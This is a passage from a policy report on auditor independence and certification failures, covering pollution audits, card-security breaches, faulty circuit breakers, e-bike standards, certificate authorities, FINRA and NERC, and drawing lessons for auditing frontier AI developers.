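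The most troubling case is from Finland, where courts had fined two forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas. The companies' auditors left the fines out of their reports, and both companies kept their certificates. A court fine is much easier to find than illegal felling in a remote forest, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the omission. The auditors may have thought the offences too minor to report, but readers would have wanted to know about them.

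### Which remedies work?

The evidence is strongest for having a third party assign auditors, paying them from a common pool and repeating some of their measurements. But Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together, and they think some of them would do little alone. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better audits. Even with checks, an auditor who depends on plants for work still gains from being known as lenient. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a real audit.

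The central pool in Gujarat also contained money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would agree to pay into one. They might have resisted, because plants in the old system were paying only about half as much per audit.

Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that auditors had still been hiding some of it. Repeat checks may also help by themselves, because auditors in the old system seemed to report more accurately when the engineers had recently checked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

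The evidence for rotation is much weaker. Gujarat already required plants to change audit firms at least every three years, and the old system still produced false reports. If a plant can choose its next auditor, it can replace one lenient firm with another. Rotating individual auditors may help a little, judging by the 4% difference at factories.

A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better when this takes a lot of effort, as it does with a large company's accounts. It would probably take even more effort at a frontier AI developer.

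The evidence that legal liability makes auditors more honest is only indirect. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers improved its procedures after losing the Hydrolevel case, but it was a standard setter, not an auditor. Liability also depends on someone tracing the harm to a bad audit, which is much harder for a slightly dirtier river than for a factory fire.

A public overseer can license auditors and punish bad ones. In 2002 the United States created one for the auditors of public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that can investigate and fine them. But Gujarat's regulator could already remove dishonest auditors before the experiment, and most of them could ignore that threat because nobody was repeating their measurements. An overseer probably needs its own evidence about individual audits before its powers make much difference.

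### Proposals for auditing AI developers

The six companies that signed the White House accord have each promised to hire an external auditor, and each can choose its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for how such audits should work. It calls for auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, using confidential information about its models and the company itself.

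The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends this level for all frontier developers, and the second level, in which auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word, for the most advanced. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. These levels matter because even a perfectly independent auditor can't report what a company has hidden from it.

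The summary of their proposal touches on most of the remedies above, in some cases only loosely:

| Remedy | Closest recommendation by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor |
| Pooled fees | Urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies' money |
| Rotation | Waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors |
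| Repeat checks | Funding for published assessments of the quality of audits and auditors |
| Auditor liability | Legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in liability |
| Public overseer | A non-profit like the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Their summary is most specific about the overseer and least specific about payment, although an appendix covers alternatives to having the audited company pay. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that payment should take priority over the overseer. Standard contract terms could help, for example by making it harder to dismiss an auditor mid-audit. But a developer that can choose a different auditor next year still has most of the power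 the Gujarat plants had.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. They know more about this work than almost anyone, and their employers could gain if AI assessments became standard. Being listed as an author doesn't imply that a contributor or their employer endorses every claim.

The same caution applies to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article about the White House accord. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer or what makes an assessor independent. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then review them favourably.

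Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. These would be useful, but none would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own assessor. Established assessment firms have reason to favor minimum qualifications, which keep out some competitors, but they have less reason to favor random assignment of assessors, which would make their skill at winning clients much less valuable.

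SAFA could come closer to the Gujarat system by collecting fees from its members and assigning auditors to them. American nuclear plants already accept something similar, since they can't switch from INPO to a rival. The main obstacle would be a shortage of auditors. Random assignment needs several qualified candidates for each job, and few organisations have tested frontier models from the inside. Some of them also already have agreements with the developers they would audit.

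Repeat checks might be easier to arrange for AI models, because a second auditor could test a saved copy of the same model, which wouldn't change between visits as chimney smoke does. With six companies each audited once a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about one repeat a year, so it would probably make more sense to repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. But two honest auditors could run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether the result is dangerous, whereas a soot reading is either above the limit or below it. SAFA would have to tell those disagreements apart from leniency before it could reward auditors for accuracy.

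## What happens when a certified firm or product fails?

Some certified firms and products will fail under any private regime, because even honest, well-paid auditors miss things and firms can stop following the rules after passing an audit. A lot then depends on who finds the failure, what happens to the certificate, whether anyone changes the standard, and how long all this takes.

### Two breaches at compliant companies

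Heartland Payment Systems, an American company, processed card payments for about 250,000 merchants. It passed an assessment against PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, in April 2008, according to Electronic Payments International. On 20 January 2009 it announced that malicious software had exposed card data on its network.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems* records that Visa and Mastercard noticed suspicious activity and alerted Heartland. Unlike an assessor, the networks see fraud on cards from many banks, so they can look for a company that handled all the stolen cards.

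Visa had removed Heartland from its public list of compliant companies by 12 March, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach, but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). Heartland could keep processing payments under stricter controls. It passed a new assessment on 30 April and went back on the list after roughly seven weeks.

Electronic Payments International thought Heartland had suffered less damage than expected. The value of Heartland's transactions rose 17.4% in the first quarter of 2009, but most of that quarter came before the delisting, so the increase mainly shows that merchants didn't leave in large numbers when they learned of the breach. The breach itself cost Heartland far more than the delisting did. Visa announced that Heartland had agreed to a settlement of up to $60 million for banks that had issued Visa cards.

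Target, one of the largest American retailers, suffered a data theft within months of being certified. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate that its systems were certified as compliant "as recently as September 2013", Digital Transactions reported. In November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Justice Department alerted Target on 12 December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put Target's costs at $248 million.

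Within days of the breach, Target hired Verizon to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, which showed that an intruder inside the network could reach every cash register in every Target store. PCI DSS recommends separating card systems from the rest of a network but doesn't require it. A company that doesn't separate them has to secure everything that could reach the card data, which is very hard for a chain of Target's size. So the breach may have exposed a weakness in the standard as well as in Target's security.

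### Was any breached company compliant?

The card networks have tended to say that breached companies were not compliant at the time. *Visa security summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* quotes a speech in which Visa accepted that Heartland had "validated PCI compliance" but blamed a "lack of ongoing vigilance" afterwards. Target later told investors that the networks' forensic investigator had found it noncompliant at the time of its breach, although an outside assessor had passed it that autumn.

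Even if every breached company was out of compliance with PCI DSS, that is very weak evidence that the standard works. In Verizon's figures for 2023, only about 14% of previously certified organisations had every control in place at an interim check. If the standard did nothing to prevent breaches, thieves would be equally likely to succeed against compliant and non-compliant companies. Investigators would still find a lapse at about 86% of the victims, and probably more, since they look harder than assessors do.

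A better test would determine whether the missing control would have stopped the attack, and how often similar companies without a breach had the same lapse.

Withdrawing certificates after a breach makes the standard's record look even better without improving anyone's security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 certified companies suffer a breach in a year, a rate of 3%. If the networks then declare all 30 non-compliant, the recorded breach rate among the remaining 970 compliant companies is zero.

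Rich Mogull, a security consultant, told SC Magazine that "many are certified and then found non-compliant after the breach", which he took as a sign that the certification process was flawed. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have delisted Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another breached processor, more to protect itself from lawsuits than to punish them.

In Visa's defence, a yearly assessment can't guarantee security for the rest of the year, and a company that drops a control has broken the rules. But either Heartland's fault appeared after the April assessment, in which case checking once a year wasn't enough, or the assessor missed it. Federal prosecutors later dated the first attack on Heartland's corporate network to December 2007, four months before the assessment. The thieves may have reached the payment systems only later, but it is hard to blame the breach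 entirely on Heartland becoming careless after it passed.

The standard changed slowly. In 2011 the PCI council published an optional standard for encrypting card data from the shop's terminal onwards, a protection Heartland had promoted after its breach. According to eWeek's *PCI Set to Testify on Security Standards*, the council's general manager, Bob Russo, said after the Target breach that it was too early to tell what had gone wrong and that the standard already covered this kind of malware. In 2016 the council required more administrators to use a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to enter card systems. It is hard to say how much the Target breach influenced this change.

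### The circuit breakers that didn't trip

Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit breakers with UL's mark for years, although many failed UL's tests. A breaker is supposed to cut off the current when a circuit carries too much. UL's standard requires it to do so within set times at 135% and 200% of its rated current.

Federal Pacific's own staff ran these tests on the breakers at the company's plant while a UL inspector watched, according to *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (Aronstein, 2024). Aronstein is an engineer who studied the breakers for the federal government in the early 1980s. The company cheated, and UL said it had not known.

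The fraud was discovered because the company was sold. Reliance Electric, an Exxon subsidiary, bought Federal Pacific in 1979 and ran its own tests. In July 1980, Reliance Electric (1980) announced that UL labels for most of the breakers appeared to have been "obtained through improper practices" and stopped shipping the affected breakers. Reliance had less to lose by admitting this than the previous owners did, and it soon sued the company that had taken on their liabilities.

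UL reportedly delisted nearly the whole range of Federal Pacific breakers for a time. That could stop new sales, but it did nothing about breakers already installed. In Maritime Reporter (1981), Federal Pacific warned owners to replace or modify certain models, mostly commercial and industrial ones. The company did not do the same for home breakers, according to a forum post, *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*.

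The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's tests, but Reliance argued that they were not hazardous in normal household use. Settling the question would have cost the agency several million dollars of its $34 million annual budget, so it closed the case (CPSC, 1983). In 2011, it added a note to its 1983 announcement saying it had never determined whether the breakers were safe.

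A New Jersey court ruled in 2002 that Federal Pacific had committed consumer fraud. ASHI's *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005) reports that only original owners of the equipment could claim, and had until April 2005 to do so. By then, few people who had bought a panel in the 1970s still owned it.

Aronstein and another engineer have since tested breakers from homes. Of 718 double-pole breakers, the type that feeds a clothes dryer, 42% failed to trip at 135% of their rated current. About 8% jammed or failed to trip even at double the rated current. For single-pole breakers, the rates were 13% and 0.3%.

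He estimates that faulty Federal Pacific breakers lead to about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. The estimate is indirect because fire investigators rarely check whether a breaker worked. He relied on contributed samples, and some new breakers from other brands also failed often at 135%. The true toll could be much lower, but a breaker that jams shut gives no protection, and millions of homes still have this equipment.

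The weak point was that UL let the manufacturer of the faulty breakers run the test. UL's inspector could watch the instruments but apparently couldn't tell that the company had rigged the result. UL's written standard doesn't seem to have been the problem, since a test run honestly would have caught the faults.

### Hoverboards and e-bikes

UL responded much faster when hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received reports of 52 fires between 1 December and 17 February. By then UL had published UL 2272, a set of tests for the hoverboards' electrical systems. CPSC's *Chairman's hoverboard press statement* praised UL for its speed.

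Some hoverboards had safety marks that covered only parts such as the battery or charger, which manufacturers could already get tested separately. Others had counterfeit marks. UL (2016) explains that individually safe parts can be dangerous together if they don't match. Testers therefore try to overcharge the whole hoverboard with one of its protections disabled. They also drop it three times onto concrete from about a metre.

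The agency gave the new tests force almost immediately, telling sellers on 18 February 2016 that it considered any hoverboard that failed them defective and might seize it at the border. By then, more than 60 airlines had banned hoverboards, and retailers including Amazon and Target had stopped selling them. In July, ten companies recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). UL 2272 became a full standard in November.

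The fires continued, though less often. By February 2018 the agency had counted 283 fires or cases of overheating, Kaye (2018) wrote in a letter to the industry. That works out to roughly 10 a month after the first warning letter, compared with 20 a month before it. The count before the letter covered only fires, so the actual drop was probably larger, but those early months also included the Christmas rush.

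Kaye wrote that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved hoverboards that did not comply with the standard. This is encouraging, but most hoverboards in use may not have complied, because so many people bought them before the standard existed.

A certification label did not guarantee safety either. In April 2022 a fire in Hellertown, Pennsylvania, killed two sisters, aged 10 and 15, and local officials traced it to the battery of a Jetson Rogue hoverboard. Bicycle Retailer (2023) reports that the model was labelled as certified to UL 2272. UL had written the tests quickly, but the recall was slow. CPSC's *Jetson Electric Bikes Recalls 42-Volt Rogue Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2023) announced the recall of about 53,000 of the hoverboards almost exactly a year after the fire.

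UL Standards & Engagement published UL 2849, a standard for e-bikes' electrical systems, in 2020, but New York City didn't require certification until 2023, as battery fires were killing more people each year. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 39* (2023), which took effect in mid-September, bars anyone from selling or renting out an e-bike, scooter or battery that an accredited laboratory hasn't certified to the relevant UL standard.

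A first violation carried no penalty, and later ones carried penalties of up to $1,000 for each product line. New York City's fire department can now enforce the certification rules too, and the city can close repeat offenders, according to New York City Council's *Strengthened Regulations Now Allow City to Shut Down Repeat Violators*.

| Year | Battery fires in New York City | Of which outdoors | Deaths |
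|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 | – | 4 |
| 2022 | 200 | – | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 90 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 133 | 6 |
| 2025 | 138 by July | 48 by July | 1 in the full year |
| 2026 | 235 by July | 137 by July | 1 by July |

The totals for fires and deaths up to 2023 come from UL Standards & Engagement's *Deaths From E-Bike Fires Declining in New York City* (2024). The other figures, including the 2023 count of outdoor fires, come from the city's fire department (FDNY, 2025) and Mixson's *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (2026).

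The new standard doesn't seem to be the main reason deaths fell. Indoor fires fell from 178 in 2023 to 144 in 2024. At the 2023 rate of deaths per fire, the 2024 fires would have killed about 15 people, but they killed 6. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer deaths per indoor fire. Certified batteries might burn less violently, but charging batteries away from the front door would also make fires less deadly. Luck could also explain part of the drop, because the numbers are small and a single fire can kill several people.

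The law covers sales, so it left existing e-bikes on the road. The fire department credits public education and inspections for the fall in deaths. *Deaths from NYC e-bike fires fell to one in 2025*, published by the standard setter UL Standards & Engagement, also mentions a trade-in scheme for delivery workers' uncertified bikes. By July 2026 there had been 98 indoor fires, up from 90 a year earlier, and outdoor fires had almost tripled. This doesn't show that certification failed, because the number of e-bikes may have grown too.

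### Illegal wood with valid papers

In June 2020 the campaign group Earthsight reported that IKEA was selling tens of thousands of chairs a year made from illegal Ukrainian wood, which came through FSC-certified supply chains. Ukrainian law protects animals such as bears and lynx during a "silence period" in spring, but Earthsight found that loggers were illegally felling trees at about 100 sites each spring, according to a summary in Book Chain Project's *Flatpåcked Förests* (2020). It also found no sign of the environmental assessments that the law required before felling.

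Ukrainian inspectors had already recorded in 2018 that one state forestry enterprise was illegally granting logging permits during the silence period. A campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Ikea using illegally sourced wood from Ukraine, campaigners say* (2020) said that the inspectors could have fined the enterprise only $20 and didn't fine it at all. The logging continued in 2019 and 2020. Obeying the law is one of FSC's principles, so a certifier should probably have asked for the inspectors' findings.

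After Earthsight published its report, the Ukrainian authorities opened criminal proceedings against the enterprise, and IKEA asked FSC to audit its supply chain. FSC replied that it was "fully aware of the difficult environment in Ukraine", including corruption, as quoted in Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020). If so, it had good reason to check Ukrainian wood more carefully than most. A month after the report, Earthsight's *FSC digs heels in as pressure builds for it to act* (2020) called FSC's response passive, though Earthsight was the accuser and therefore not neutral. The next year, Earthsight found illegal Russian wood in IKEA's children's furniture, again with FSC's approval. Its report *The illegal Russian wood hidden inside Ikea children's furniture* accused IKEA and FSC of ignoring the lessons of Ukraine.

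FSC has since put more effort into verifying transactions. Its accreditor collects sales records along a supply chain and compares what each company sold as certified with what its customers bought. Suppose a sawmill had enough certified logs for 60 lorry loads of planks, but its customers report buying 100 certified loads. The mill must have passed off 40 loads of other wood as certified. An annual audit of each company alone could easily miss this, because each set of books can look fine.

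This is an improvement, but it wouldn't have caught the wood in Earthsight's report, because the forest manager, the sawmill and the furniture maker could all have recorded the same volume correctly. The alleged offence was felling the trees at the wrong time of year without an environmental assessment, and only someone who checked the forest or its permits would have found it.

### How browser makers drop a certificate authority

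When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site really belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority confirms who controls the web address and issues a digital certificate, which the browser verifies. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can vouch for almost any website, so one careless company can endanger people who have never heard of it.

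Certificate authorities and browser makers write shared rules through an industry group, and outside auditors check the authorities every year. But the browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust. If a browser maker drops an authority, people using that browser see a warning instead of the page when they visit sites with the authority's certificates, and the sites' owners quickly buy certificates elsewhere.

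DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, was the clearest early case of a certified firm failing. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

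In late August an Iranian user reported a Chrome warning on Google's help forum. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Within about two days of the post, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced that they would stop trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Removing even this small authority was awkward because the Dutch government used its certificates. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request.

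Google had caught the false certificate only because it had protected its own sites in advance. Afterwards its engineers developed public logs that any site can use. An authority sends each new certificate to a log, a searchable public list whose entries nobody can secretly remove. The log returns a signed timestamp, and the browser rejects a certificate without one. A bank, for example, can watch the logs for certificates it never asked for. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018.

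The logs made violations much easier to prove, because a company like Symantec could no longer control the evidence. In 2015 Google noticed certificates for its own sites that it hadn't requested. Symantec said that its staff had issued 23 certificates improperly during tests. Outsiders found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec eventually counted more than 2,600. In January 2017 a researcher found another batch in the logs. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies, and that this put at least 30,000 certificates in doubt. Symantec said the number was 127.

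Symantec was too large for browsers to reject all at once, as they had DigiNotar. In 2015 it had issued more than 30% of the certificates in use on the web. Rejecting them all overnight would have cut people off from many legitimate sites or taught them to click through the warnings. Google proposed removing Symantec in March 2017 and negotiated a timetable. Chrome rejected the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates.

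Browser makers have since found a less disruptive way to withdraw trust. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority that had repeatedly broken the rules and been slow to revoke faulty certificates. Certificates logged before a cutoff in November stayed valid until they expired, usually within about a year. CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates* notes that Apple and Mozilla also withdrew trust. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

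An authority would struggle to evade the cutoff by backdating a certificate, because it can't change the date on which an independent log received the certificate. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says that an authority that keeps breaking the rules during this period may be removed sooner. This gentler method wouldn't have been safe for DigiNotar, because nobody could be sure which false certificates were still in circulation.

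In 2025, Google again withdrew trust from certificate authorities, this time Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, Chrome stopped trusting certificates that they issued after 31 July, two months after the announcement. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* says that an authority stays on Chrome's list only if its value to users "exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion", so an authority can lose its place before anyone has exploited its mistakes.

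The main removals announced for 2026 look like maintenance. Chrome was due to drop three of DigiCert's root certificates in July. These are the master certificates on which an authority's other certificates depend. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* attributes the change to a rule that authorities must keep separate roots for websites. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* lists the end of website trust for two old Entrust roots now under Sectigo's name.

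This system gives browser makers a great deal of power. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors. The logs limit the risk of unfair decisions because anyone can check the evidence, and in Entrust's case it helped that Apple and Mozilla acted too. But a small authority would still be unlikely to survive if only Chrome rejected it.

### What separates fast repair from slow

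Responses were fastest where outsiders could see the failure without asking the certified firm. Anyone can search a certificate log, and hoverboard fires are hard to conceal. By contrast, Federal Pacific produced its own test results, and the best evidence about a card breach usually stays with the company, its investigators and the card networks. Public evidence is not enough, though, if nobody with power over the certificates acts on it, as happened when Ukraine's inspectors recorded the illegal permits.

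It also matters whether a gatekeeper can disable products already in use. Browser makers can reject a bad certificate almost anywhere in the world by updating their software. No one could remotely disable Federal Pacific's circuit breakers, and replacing them would have meant sending electricians to millions of homes.

The disruption from removing a member explains much of the rest. Chrome loses little when it removes a small certificate authority, because websites can buy a certificate elsewhere the same day. Visa would have disrupted some 250,000 merchants by cutting off Heartland. Symantec's customers needed time to switch, so even Google took 19 months to finish removing it. A private body that wants to be able to remove a large member should probably plan in advance how to replace it.

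All these regimes learned from past harm. UL wrote its hoverboard tests after the fires, and New York required certified e-bikes after people had died. Entrust's removal came closest to prevention, since there was no known attack on its customers, but it depended on logs that Google's engineers developed after the spying in Iran. Learning from harm is tolerable when early failures are small, but much less so when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

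| Case | Who found the failure | What happened to the certificate | Did the standard change? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland | Visa and Mastercard | Visa delisted it for about seven weeks | Optional encryption standard in 2011 | Seven weeks to delist, over two years for the new standard |
| Target | Justice Department | The networks' investigator later disputed its compliance | Stronger login rules in 2016, perhaps unrelated | Over two years |
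| Federal Pacific | Its new owner | UL reportedly delisted most breakers for a time | No sign of a change | 22 years from disclosure to the fraud ruling |
| Hoverboards | Owners and fire departments | Many had none, or marks for parts only | Yes, UL 2272 | About three months for the first tests, a year for the full standard |
| New York e-bikes | Fire department | The city banned sales without one | The standard already existed | Three years from standard to law |
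| Ukrainian timber | State inspectors, then Earthsight | FSC had responded passively a month later, according to Earthsight | More checks on transactions, which would have missed this case | Two years from the inspectors' finding to Earthsight's report |
| DigiNotar | A user in Iran | Browser makers withdrew trust | Yes, public logs | About two days to act, nearly seven years until Chrome required logs for all |
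| Symantec | Google and outside researchers | Google withdrew trust in stages | Chrome extended logging to all authorities | 19 months from proposal to full removal |
| Entrust | Browser makers and outside researchers | New certificates lost trust | No major change | Under five months from announcement to cutoff |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Google | New certificates lost trust in Chrome | No major change | Two months from announcement to cutoff |

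## What does a government add when it stands behind a private body?

A government can make membership in a private body a legal requirement. Federal law requires brokerage firms that trade for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop that business. A certificate authority that Chrome drops also loses its customers, but because of Google's choice rather than a law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled SAFA on FINRA, but most of FINRA's power comes from the membership law and from supervision by a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and SAFA would start without either kind of backing.

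### How FINRA works

In 1934 Congress created the SEC and let stock exchanges go on governing themselves under its supervision. Four years later Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes William Douglas, then the SEC chairman, as saying the government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Brokers could still avoid joining the brokers' association by registering directly with the SEC, until Congress closed that route in 1983. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

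FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and is funded by fees on the industry. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), then a Harvard law student, puts its budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as much as the SEC's, and calls for a similar body for AI.

Compulsory membership removes the main limit on what a private body can demand. A fish canner can resign to escape a large fine, but a broker can't leave FINRA and stay in business, so it will pay almost any fine smaller than the value of the firm.

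FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones go out for public comment first and often take a few months. The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

A case against a firm usually goes like this:

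1. FINRA's examiners inspect every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They also follow up complaints and suspicious trades.
2. If they find a violation, the firm usually settles. Otherwise a panel hears the case, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.
3. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA.
4. It can then appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty.
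5. After that it can go to a federal appeals court.

In the early 2020s, FINRA's fines totaled roughly $50 million to $100 million a year. It suspended or barred several hundred people in a typical year and expelled only a few firms. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The fine was about 3% of Robinhood's revenue that year. In March 2025 Robinhood agreed to pay another $26 million, partly for weak checks against money laundering.

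### What FINRA missed

FINRA's predecessor, a dealers' association, ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers on it. Prices there moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Buying 1,000 shares and selling them again therefore cost an investor at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. The economists had used ordinary price records that the association also had. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its members. According to Thomas, the scandal also led the SEC to require seats for the public on the association's board.

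Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud counts at least as much against the public regulator, the SEC, as against the private one, FINRA. Madoff, who confessed in December 2008, had run a member firm for decades and had once chaired Nasdaq. FINRA argued in its defence that the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which it had no authority to inspect. The SEC did have that authority, and its own inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff but failed to uncover the fraud.

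FINRA has less of an excuse for its handling of Allen Stanford, whose bank in Antigua sold certificates of deposit in a fraud of about $7 billion. A review that FINRA's board ordered in 2009 found that at least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff hesitated to act partly because they doubted that the certificates were legally securities.

Research on individual brokers is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used the records that FINRA publishes on everyone registered as a broker, covering 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty. They were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within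 a year, although FINRA could have barred more of them.

Brokers can also ask FINRA's arbitrators to erase a complaint from the public record. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in misconduct afterwards. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

This evidence doesn't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because every broker is a member and there are no non-members to compare them with. The count of offenders exists only because FINRA makes firms disclose them.

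There is better evidence that the strength of a supervisor matters. In 2012 a change in the law moved many mid-sized investment advisers from SEC oversight to state regulators, who generally had fewer resources. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) found that customer complaints against those advisers rose by 30% to 40%, relative to advisers who hadn't moved. Both overseers were public, though, so the study can't show whether a private body does better or worse than an agency.

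### Can a private body put a company out of business?

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, has brought the most serious recent challenge to FINRA's powers. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled, partly for charging customers unreasonable fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account, and ordered it to stop charging them. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and began a faster procedure, which could force Alpine out of the industry before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine sued, arguing that Congress can't give a private organisation this kind of power.

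Congress may let private bodies help regulate, but courts have required that public officials keep final authority. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably can't use its fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the merits. A brokerage that has to close while it waits for a review may have no business left even if it wins. The court let the rest of FINRA's case continue.

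That ruling was only preliminary. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, so the case went back to the lower court without a final ruling on the larger question of whether FINRA's whole structure is constitutional.

The same doctrine has been applied to a newer private body, the national authority for horse racing. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law that gave the authority its powers, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Courts have since disagreed about whether the authority's enforcement powers are lawful.

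A law for AI could probably let a private body write and run tests, but it would be legally vulnerable if it let that body block a model before any review. Adding approvals and appeals could fix this, but the Cato Institute points out that each one makes the private body slower and more like the agency it was supposed to improve on. That has already happened in securities, where Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975 after finding gaps in the private bodies' performance.

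The delay matters more for some decisions than for others. Waiting a week for an agency to confirm a new test is a nuisance, but a six-month appeal over a blocked model could outlast the model's commercial life, even if the developer was right to contest the block.

### The electric grid's rules become law

The power industry set up the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968 after a large blackout, but it could not penalise anyone until it got legal backing almost 40 years later. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The local utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow into its power lines, and its operators didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, and their first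 recommendation was to make the rules compulsory.

In 2005, Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid. NERC, a private body, still writes the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve them. The first 83 became binding in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In 2009, a Florida utility paid $25 million over a blackout the year before.

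Legal force helps only if someone has written a rule to enforce. After a cold spell shut down Texas power plants in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect them against freezing, but the recommendation wasn't binding. In February 2021 a worse storm caused blackouts across the state, and Texas officially attributed 246 deaths to it. NERC's first binding standards on cold weather took effect in 2023. Thomas identifies a gap in the law that may be relevant. The commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate.

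### What changes under antitrust law

When competitors agree on how long to test a product before selling it, they can be seen as agreeing to restrict supply. Statutory backing makes such agreements much safer legally, as long as the government actually supervises them.

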